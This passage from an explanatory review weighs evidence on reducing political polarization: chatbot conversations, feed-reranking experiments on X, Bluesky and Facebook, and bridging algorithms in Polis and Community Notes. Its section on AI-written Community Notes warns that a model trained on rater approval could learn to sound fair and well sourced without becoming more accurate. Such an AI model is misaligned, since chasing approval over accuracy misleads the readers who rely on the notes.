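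| Walter, first trial | Up to six minutes with a chatbot arguing for the midpoint | Opinions 0.39 points closer to the midpoint, no change in warmth | Opinions still closer after a month |

Arguments may have longer-lasting effects than a pleasant encounter with an imaginary opponent, but one trial on one issue cannot establish that. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, the only effect that clearly lasted was an unhelpful result in which people whose chatbot had posed as a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

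Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might make the warmth last, since a chatbot is always available. But experiments in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) found no evidence that repeating other depolarization treatments made their effects much larger or more durable.

Talking with a chatbot could also help by leading people to talk with each other. In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 1,069 Democrats and Republicans a choice between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death. Of those who had just talked with a chatbot playing the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs.

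People are also less reluctant to talk with a chatbot than with a human opponent. In a separate study, participants on average considered three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot playing an opponent. This is a large improvement, but many people would still rather avoid the chatbot.

Commercial incentives could make that reluctance worse. Walter found that people enjoyed and trusted the depolarizing chatbot less than the validating one, and Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with the conversations that challenged their expectations. A company that trained its chatbot to maximize user satisfaction would therefore tend to steer it away from the behavior that reduced polarization in these trials.

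## Field experiments that change what social media feeds show

A platform can change how its feed ranks posts without asking users to do anything, so the change can reach everyone who opens the app, including people who would decline to talk with a chatbot. Researchers have tested replacing the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed and moving particular kinds of posts up or down. Chronological feeds have not measurably reduced hostility between parties, but some of the more targeted changes have reduced it slightly.

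### Switching the algorithm off, and on

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, without predicting what will interest them. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave this feed to some Facebook and Instagram users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that these users used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues list two other Meta experiments with null results, one that reduced reshared posts and one that demoted like-minded sources.

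Gauthier and colleagues point out that these results do not prove that ranking algorithms have no political effect. If an algorithm changes people when they first use it and the change lasts, switching the algorithm off later will not undo it.

They tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithm. The researchers paid a random half of all participants to use the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks and the other half to use the chronological one. Some people therefore turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest carried on as before. The final survey covered 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. The table compares those who changed feeds with those who kept their original one, in percentage points:

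| | Turned the algorithm on | Turned the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction among people who turned the algorithm on.

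Low statistical power cannot explain the difference, because the group that started on the algorithm was far larger. For opinion on the Trump investigations, the published p-value implies that turning the algorithm off changed the figure by between −3.6 and +1.6 points, which excludes a fall as large as the 5.5-point rise.

The accounts people followed may explain this. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they returned to the chronological feed. Participants who already used the algorithm had probably followed such accounts before the experiment began. But Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign the starting feeds, so the minority who had chosen the chronological one may be more responsive to the algorithm than other people.

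Affective polarization did not change significantly. The shift in policy opinions could still have affected issue polarization, depending on whose opinions moved. The researchers infer that the effect on opinions about the Trump investigations was strongest among Trump's more loyal supporters, which would push the parties further apart.

### What engagement ranking amplifies

The lack of any effect on hostility is surprising, because engagement ranking puts more hostile posts in feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 American Twitter users. Each person answered questions about the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed.

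Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and expressed more animosity toward the opposing side, each by 0.24 SD. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Readers said that the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. These immediate reactions to particular tweets may fade too quickly to affect how someone rates the other party weeks later. That would reconcile this audit with the null result that Gauthier and colleagues found on the same platform a few months later.

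Outside researchers normally cannot control a platform's algorithm, but Bluesky, a smaller network, lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed that maximized engagement contained more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed. The largest increases were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%.

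People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, but they did not post, like or share differently. They also underestimated how much other users disapproved of toxic posts. The third feed reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by demoting people who posted unusually often. It contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Since Bluesky's users lean left, the experiment provides little evidence about how Republicans on a more balanced network would respond.

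People's own behavior may help explain why engagement ranking selects posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values that 715 American X users reported in a survey, such as tolerance and hedonism, with the posts in their feeds in late 2024. Posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from other signals. The pattern was strongest among Democrats, and Epstein said he could not identify why. The study was observational, so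 it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X changed the ranking in July 2026 to favor replies to friends' posts, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the audits of 2023 and 2024 describe a ranker that X no longer uses. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, had already warned that what was true of Twitter four years earlier might not be relevant to X.

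Epstein's team has also built a browser extension that reranks a feed by the user's stated values. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), he accepts that such a feed could merely reflect people's tastes.

### Reranking a feed with a browser extension

Browser extensions let researchers test a new ranking without the platform's permission. When someone opens X on a computer, X's server sends the browser a batch of posts it has already selected and ranked. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a language model or a smaller classifier scores each post. The server sends back a new order, and the page displays the posts as if X had ranked them that way.

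In the version Stray and colleagues built, the server reranked 50 posts at a time on X and Reddit. On Facebook it reranked ten posts first and then another 35, because Facebook sends posts in groups of five and people would have waited too long for 50. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were.

A slow feed could drive people away whatever its content, so the researchers gave everyone the same delay. The server took 500 milliseconds to return each batch of posts, even for the control group, whose posts stayed in their original order. Before any reranking began, everyone used the extension for at least two weeks while the delay gradually increased.

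The method does not work in phone apps, where most people use social media. It can only rearrange posts the platform has already selected, unless the researchers insert posts from elsewhere. Because the classifiers analyze text, they may misjudge a post whose meaning depends on an image or video.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension to change how many hostile and antidemocratic posts people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the eight features that a language model looked for in each political post:

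- hostility toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- reluctance to associate with opponents
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The extension acted only on posts with at least four of the eight features, so it left a good deal of ordinary partisan insult in the feed. For example, a post that calls the other party's voters evil, rejects any compromise with them and tells readers to drop them as friends has three of the features, so it keeps its place. If it also excuses violence against those voters, it has four and counts as hostile.

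The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and 1,256 people completed the study. The study lasted ten days, and the treatment groups saw their normal feeds for the first three days and reranked feeds for the other seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to match the participant's own politics. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed no posts because they were wary of concerns about censorship.

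A day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% interval: 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference in effect between the parties in either experiment.

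Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. But the researchers made opposite changes in separate groups and found opposite effects, which would be unlikely if neither effect were real. Participants also seem unlikely to have been trying to please the researchers, since 74% said they had noticed no change in their experience of X.

Before the reranking, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what people saw, or roughly 17 of the 158 posts they viewed on an average day. Demotion cut this exposure by 91%, while the insertions raised it by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. Perhaps people's feelings toward the other party worsen most when their own side attacks it. All the inserted posts came from their own side, while the demoted ones came from both. The experiments did not compare attacks from the two sides, so this is a guess.

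In brief surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger (by 5.05 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.68 points) when they saw fewer hostile posts. These effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted beyond the following day.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, chose two of its five rankers themselves and selected the other three through a competition among researchers:

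- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by the average of six classifier scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts scores for manipulative persuasion, such as fearmongering and scapegoating, and for toxicity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans. GPT-4o picks them in advance and screens out conspiracy theories and posts meant to provoke outrage.
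- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts on political or social issues with posts on such issues that a language model expects both parties to value.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, on topics similar to those already in the user's feed. Half come from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. They make up no more than 15% of what a person sees in a day.

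The first two rankers can order the same posts differently. Suppose post A scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity, and post B scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. *Uprank Bridging* ranks A higher because A has the higher bridging score. The other ranker subtracts half the persuasion score and half the toxicity score from the bridging score. A gets 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2 and B gets 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.4, so B ranks higher.

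The trial produced these estimates, in which asterisks mark effects that are significant at the 5% level:

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
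| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* did without clearly worsening people's experience. But the estimates are too imprecise to rank the five. For example, *Add News* and *Diverse Approval* differ by 0.033 SD on polarization, with a standard error of roughly 0.025.

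Taken together, the rankers had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supported such violence. *Challenging Stereotypes* was meant to correct misperceptions of this kind, but it made those beliefs less accurate, an effect that was close to statistically significant. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

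Knowledge of the news did not change on average, even with *Add News*, but scores fell by 0.147 SD among people who did not lean Democratic, while Democrats' scores did not clearly change. The researchers made 24 such comparisons by party, race and sex, so a few should look significant by chance. But the difference between the two groups is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A platform that looked only at the average would miss this possible harm.

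Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point reduction on the thermometer with the 2.1 degrees in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. However, Piccardi and colleagues reported warmth toward the other party, while Stray and colleagues reported the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. About half of the reduction in that gap came from people cooling toward their own party, so the figure comparable to 2.1 degrees is probably closer to 0.7 points.

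Participants in the six-month trial had less exposure to the altered feeds, which could account for much of the remaining difference. They spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in their desktop browsers, and they still saw the platforms' ordinary rankings on their phones. Participants in the ten-day experiment averaged about 44 minutes a day on X alone, and the researchers had asked them to use it daily and only through the website.

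### How much the six-month trial can establish

Many people left the trial early. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 completed the last survey. Departures in the first week cannot have distorted the comparison between groups, because reranking had not yet begun. Later departures could have distorted it if the altered feeds had driven away a particular kind of person, but the researchers found no sign of this. The share of people who completed at least one later survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between treatment and control, and the same kinds of people tended to finish in both groups.

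It is less clear whether the results apply to other people. Under 4% of the more than 250,000 people who began the screening survey ended up in the trial. All participants used Chrome, did a substantial share of their social media browsing on a computer and agreed to install research software.

The trial also measured the effect of only about three to four months of altered feeds. The two rankers based on bridging scores started on September 6, 2024. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and only on October 21 on Facebook, because of delays in developing the software. The last survey took place in mid-January.

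Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarization, user experience and time spent on the platforms. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance of three or more would be about 1%. So the rankers almost certainly had some effect, but any one of the three results could still be a false positive. The evidence is weakest for polarization, which has a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for ten outcomes would require 0.005. The effect on user experience easily meets that threshold.

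There are still reasons to believe the polarization result. The researchers named this outcome in advance, the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and both Levy and Piccardi and colleagues found small reductions by other means. The result is also compatible with the null results from Meta. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, for instance, was not precise enough to detect a reduction as small as 0.027 SD.

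Whether the effect would occur on every platform is less clear. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimated reduction fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The result in this smaller group doesn't rule out an effect on Facebook and Reddit, but the trial's evidence for such an effect depends heavily on people who also used X.

### What the changes cost in engagement

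Platforms earn money from attention, so they are unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives people away. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this trade-off can be avoided. Its main estimates are that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Relative to participants' usual time on each site, these are changes of about −7%, −11% and +11%. The changes are small in minutes, but a company is unlikely to ignore a 7% loss.

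The headline figures also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They match the separate estimates for the two rankers based on bridging scores almost to the third decimal place, as do the figures for likes, shares and other interactions. The statistical model probably caused this, because it compares people who reached the same stage of the trial on the same date, and the control group's schedule matched only those two rankers. A simple average of all five estimates gives a gain of 0.13 minutes a day on X instead of 0.32. *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by half a minute, about a sixth of the total.

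Nobody knows why time on X rose under the other rankers. Stray and colleagues take the increase as evidence that a platform's existing ranking may be worse than it needs to be for both society and the business. X's ranker may have been poor at keeping these users interested, or it may have been optimizing something other than time. Time spent is also an incomplete measure of what people get from a feed. *Challenging Stereotypes* increased time on X but worsened the experiences people reported across the three platforms.

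In the 2024 version of their paper on the ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effects on time spent, posts written or replies. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Neither difference is significant, but if the first were real, the repost rate would have fallen by more than a third. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in feelings but not to rule out a commercially important loss of engagement.

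Removing the ranking algorithm entirely probably reduces engagement more than adjusting it does. Meta's users spent less time on its platforms when they had a chronological feed, and people who turned X's algorithm on became 0.14 SD more engaged. The Bluesky experiment suggests that a platform can demote its most extreme users without making people enjoy it less, although they may still spend less time there.

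### What might happen if a whole platform changed

In these trials, nearly everyone else on the platform still saw the ordinary feed, so politicians and news outlets had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. People who become less polarized tend to share less polarizing material, and people who want an audience would have to write posts that rank well under the new system. The new ranking would also apply on phones.

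Extending the treatment to phones would almost certainly strengthen it, but it is much harder to predict how people would change what they post. A politician who learned that personal stories and expressions of compassion ranked higher could write a moving story about someone the other party had harmed. The post might score well and still make readers dislike that party. In the trial, the classifiers scored posts by people who were not trying to raise their scores, so their accuracy there may be a poor guide to their accuracy once people adapted.

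The team also says the effects of a change in ranking may compound. The published estimate combines the November and January surveys, so it cannot show whether the effect was growing.

Some of the researchers are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. If enough people adopt these feeds, authors may begin to tailor their posts to them. A large platform could run a better test by changing the ranking for everyone in some countries or language communities but not in others. Politicians and news outlets would then face the new incentives along with their audience, and researchers could compare their posts with those from places where the ranking stayed the same.

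## Bridging-based ranking in working systems

Bridging algorithms already run outside experiments, in X's Community Notes and in the consultation tool Polis. Both systems use people's votes, whereas the *Diverse Approval* ranker in the six-month feed trial relied on a language model's predictions. Researchers have learned a lot about which notes X's algorithm selects and how people can manipulate it, but much less about how it affects polarization.

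### The idea of bridging

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use the term for systems that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. They do not want to end disagreement, so a successful bridging system could reduce affective polarization without changing issue polarization. They group social media feeds, consultation software and human facilitators together because all three direct people's limited attention, and people adapt what they say to win it. A bridging system would reward people for communicating well with their opponents.

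Polis and Community Notes both use *diverse approval* as a proxy for trust and understanding, favoring items that people on different sides of a divide like. This proxy can fail. A joke about football may please both parties without improving relations between them. An honest explanation of why someone opposes abortion may help supporters of abortion rights understand that person but win little approval from them.

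### How Polis scores a statement

In a Polis consultation, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, so the groups reflect opinions within the consultation rather than party membership. It then estimates how much each group approves of a statement and multiplies the estimates:

group approval = (agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

score = approval in group 1 × approval in group 2 × …

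The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. A statement whose only vote is in favor gets an approval of 0.67 instead of 1.

Suppose a consultation has one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 300 | Agree in group of 100 | Overall approval | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 285 | 20 | 76% | 0.195 |
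| Statement B | 195 | 65 | 65% | 0.42 |

A majority ranking puts A first, while Polis puts B first. Because Polis multiplies across groups, strong approval in one group cannot make up for rejection in the other. Even if all 300 members of the larger group agreed with A, A's score would rise only to about 0.21.

Organizers in Taiwan have used Polis for public consultations on digital policy. Groups can accept a high-scoring statement without anyone changing their mind, as they can with the Habermas Machine's statements.

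### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers on X rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm under the program's original name. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

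A program computes these numbers by searching for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. X repeats the search every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Each viewpoint is a position on a single scale, and people who tend to approve of the same notes end up close together. The program uses only ratings, but on X the scale typically corresponds to political orientation (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

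Once the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point is one rating. Its horizontal position is the rater's viewpoint, and its height is the rating minus the constant and the rater's leniency. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality.

Here is an invented example with 80 raters at viewpoint +0.5 and 20 at −0.5. The constant and leniency add up to 0.2 for everyone:

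| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 80 | 0 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Second note | 64 | 14 | 78% | 0.1 | 0.55 |

For the first note, the average heights are 0.8 on one side and −0.2 on the other, so the line passes through 0.3 in the middle. For the second note, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the line passes through 0.55. X requires a quality of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It would publish only the second note, even though the first has slightly more approval.

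The program also penalizes large values, which pulls every score toward zero. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can and only the rest to quality. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they considered publishing bad notes worse than missing good ones.

The penalty also makes a note's score depend on how many people have rated it. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note began with about nine ratings that contribute nothing:

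quality = average remainder × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

The remainder is the part of a rating left after subtracting the constant, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. If the average remainder is 0.6, the note scores 0.32 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 only after eighteen. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, among other conditions. A note's status can change for two weeks after it is written, so a note shown under a post can later be removed.

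### What notes change, and how often they appear

People share misleading posts less when they can see a note. In an experiment on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to a random group of users and hid them from another. Those who saw the notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two later estimates of the effect once a post has a note: a 46% drop in reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) and a 62% reduction in spread (Chuai and colleagues). Chuai's team also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

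But most proposed notes never appear. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of X from January 2021 to January 2025 in its March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. In that study, only 8.3% of proposed notes reached the public. Laprevotte puts the current share at 9%. Some of the unpublished notes are surely bad, but another study the Board cites found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it.

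The notes that do appear often come late. The Board cites average delays of 26 hours in one study and 65.7 hours in another, and Laprevotte cites research that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% cut applies only to the last fifth of them:

0.46 × 0.20 = 0.092

A typical note would then prevent about 9% of a post's total reposts. This may be why another study that Laprevotte cites found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation as the program expanded.

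Part of the delay comes from a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes that would have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Many would never have received them, since 44% of the older notes got no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day. He proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, his rule would have published 75.4% of the notes X published, plus 35,945 others. A sample of raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as those that only X published. The rule would have saved a median of only 0.9 hours on notes published under both methods, so it would improve coverage more than speed.

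### How the two parties judge the notes

Republicans seem to find notes chosen by the bridging algorithm fairer than notes chosen by a simple vote. Twitter originally used a simple vote, publishing notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. When Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, the share of Republicans who found the notes helpful was about 10 percentage points higher for notes chosen by the bridging algorithm than for notes chosen by the vote. Among Democrats, the share was about 3 points higher.

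In a later survey of 15,935 users, nearly 80% of Democrats but about half of Republicans found the algorithm's selections helpful. Still, at least 70% of each party found them either helpful or neutral. In previous surveys, about 70% of Republicans expected professional fact-checkers to favor one side.

The notes also changed what people believed. In the later survey, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim, with no significant difference between the parties. An earlier survey found a 41% reduction, but the researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the one chosen.

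### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed this and said that only humans should rate the notes, a rule X has kept. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that AI writers have helped raise the number of helpful notes per day by 86%.

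Most of the AI notes come from X's own system, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. It works in several steps:

1. It takes posts on which users have requested a note or otherwise suggested that something is wrong, and predicts which of them are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research each selected post and draft notes. One has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
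3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve.
4. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer received only 22% of all ratings, which matters because volunteers' time is scarce. But almost every step optimizes for raters' approval. A model trained this way could learn to sound fair and well sourced to both sides without becoming more accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. Raters can catch errors if they check the sources instead of judging by tone.

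Optimization may also affect which posts get a note. An AI writer's daily note limit depends on its success rate, roughly the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. Developers therefore have a strong reason to avoid posts on which the two sides will probably disagree. X's system already discards most of the posts in its largest feed before drafting anything, including about a quarter of those on which human writers had earned a helpful note.

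In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, an independent field test, Li and Bakker (2026) found more modest results for AI writers. Of their system's notes, 13.07% reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. But raters rejected 1.12% of the AI notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human ones. The AI notes appeared later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score regardless of its quality.

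AI writers probably increase coverage, because 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June had no note from a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some volunteers may also have stopped trying. Laprevotte cites a finding that people whose first note appears publicly are much more likely to write again, so competition from AI could reduce the number of human writers, some of whom presumably also rate notes.

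### Meta's version

Meta built its own version of Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm and introduced it on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in 2025, when it ended professional fact-checking there. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites company figures of more than 1.4 million contributors, over 50,000 published notes, and more than 200 million Americans who saw a note in July 2026. In September, Meta began testing the program in 16 Latin American countries, without yet showing notes to the public. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what result would count as success.

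Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with Community Notes as it did under professional fact-checking. But the notes rarely cover the claims that fact-checkers debunk. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of those on X.

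Outsiders cannot examine Meta's system as closely as X's, because Meta does not publish its ratings. It has told the Oversight Board that it plans to release data comparable to X's, but by early November 2026 it had published only a list of recent helpful notes.

On Meta's platforms, the bridging score determines which notes appear but does not affect how posts are ranked. Meta could reduce a post's distribution when a professional fact-checker rated it false, but a note does not have that effect. Community Notes is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a platform ranked its main feed by approval from people with differing views.

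### Silence on divisive subjects

An algorithm that requires agreement between opposing groups is least useful where those groups disagree most. If a note corrects a claim that one party cares about, and most of that party's supporters rate it unhelpful, the line through its ratings becomes steeper and its quality score falls, even if the note is accurate. Mündges describes this as a veto for partisans over notes they dislike.

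Figures from the 2024 American election fit this account. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of the roughly 15,000 notes from the three days before the vote reached helpful status. The most successful ones were on subjects such as whether French has a word for "toes". But the algorithm cannot be the only cause, because the volunteers had mostly chosen other subjects before anyone rated their work. Only about 13% of all the notes from those days were about the election.

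Meta's notes were more political before the 2026 midterms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes published in the preceding month and found that about a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to correct. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context. The figure covers only published notes, while Poynter's 13% covers all proposed ones, so it does not show that Meta's system handles divisive subjects better than X's.

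Showing no note may be acceptable if the purpose is to avoid inflaming an argument. But the claims that most divide the two camps are the most likely to go without a note, which is a serious defect if the system is meant to give both camps the same facts.

### Coordinated rating

Requiring approval from both sides also makes a note easier to block than to publish, since a determined group on one side may be enough to block it. In Truong and colleagues' *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), simulated attackers who made up about 20% of raters stopped the algorithm from publishing any of the helpful notes they targeted. Other notes were unaffected, so someone who checked only the quality of published notes could miss the attack.

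People have organized campaigns to rate notes on X as unhelpful. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy on which a note reached helpful status after about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The timing suggests the campaign worked, although the note might have lost its status anyway as more people rated it. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this Telegram channel and one other.

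Groups could also try to get bad notes published. Selvam and colleagues estimate from historical data that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-rated notes over the quality threshold. They tested only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards. X has since deployed a countermeasure the researchers developed.

If X required more ratings or a higher score before showing a note, the system would be harder to manipulate, but notes written in good faith would take even longer to appear.

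### One scale for every disagreement

Community Notes places everyone on one scale, which works reasonably well in a country with two dominant parties. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it only reduced the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues add that extra scales might capture differences in taste, such as a liking for humor, and the algorithm would then reward agreement across a divide that does not matter.

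A single scale can also capture the wrong divide. An expert who advised the Oversight Board gave the example of a country with a clear conflict between liberals and conservatives, where contributors might still rate notes mainly by whether they like memes or support a particular football star. The algorithm would then publish notes that bridged whichever difference best explained the ratings. The risk is greater in societies divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste at once. The Board recommends extreme caution about introducing the program where such divisions drive political violence.

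Small minorities are especially exposed to misleading notes. If two large groups share a prejudice against a smaller one, they can agree on such a note about it, and the algorithm may treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Meta's requirement that every note include a supporting link helps only if reliable sources about the minority exist.

Polis has a related problem, because it protects a minority only if the software recognizes it as a group. Take the consultation with groups of 300 and 100 again, and suppose that 40 members of the larger group belong to a religious minority. A proposed statement wins the votes of the other 260 members and of 90 people in the smaller group, while all 40 members of the minority oppose it. With two groups, the statement scores well:

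(261/302) × (91/102) = 0.77

If the software had placed the 40 in a group of their own, the same votes would have produced a very low score:

(261/262) × (1/42) × (91/102) = 0.02

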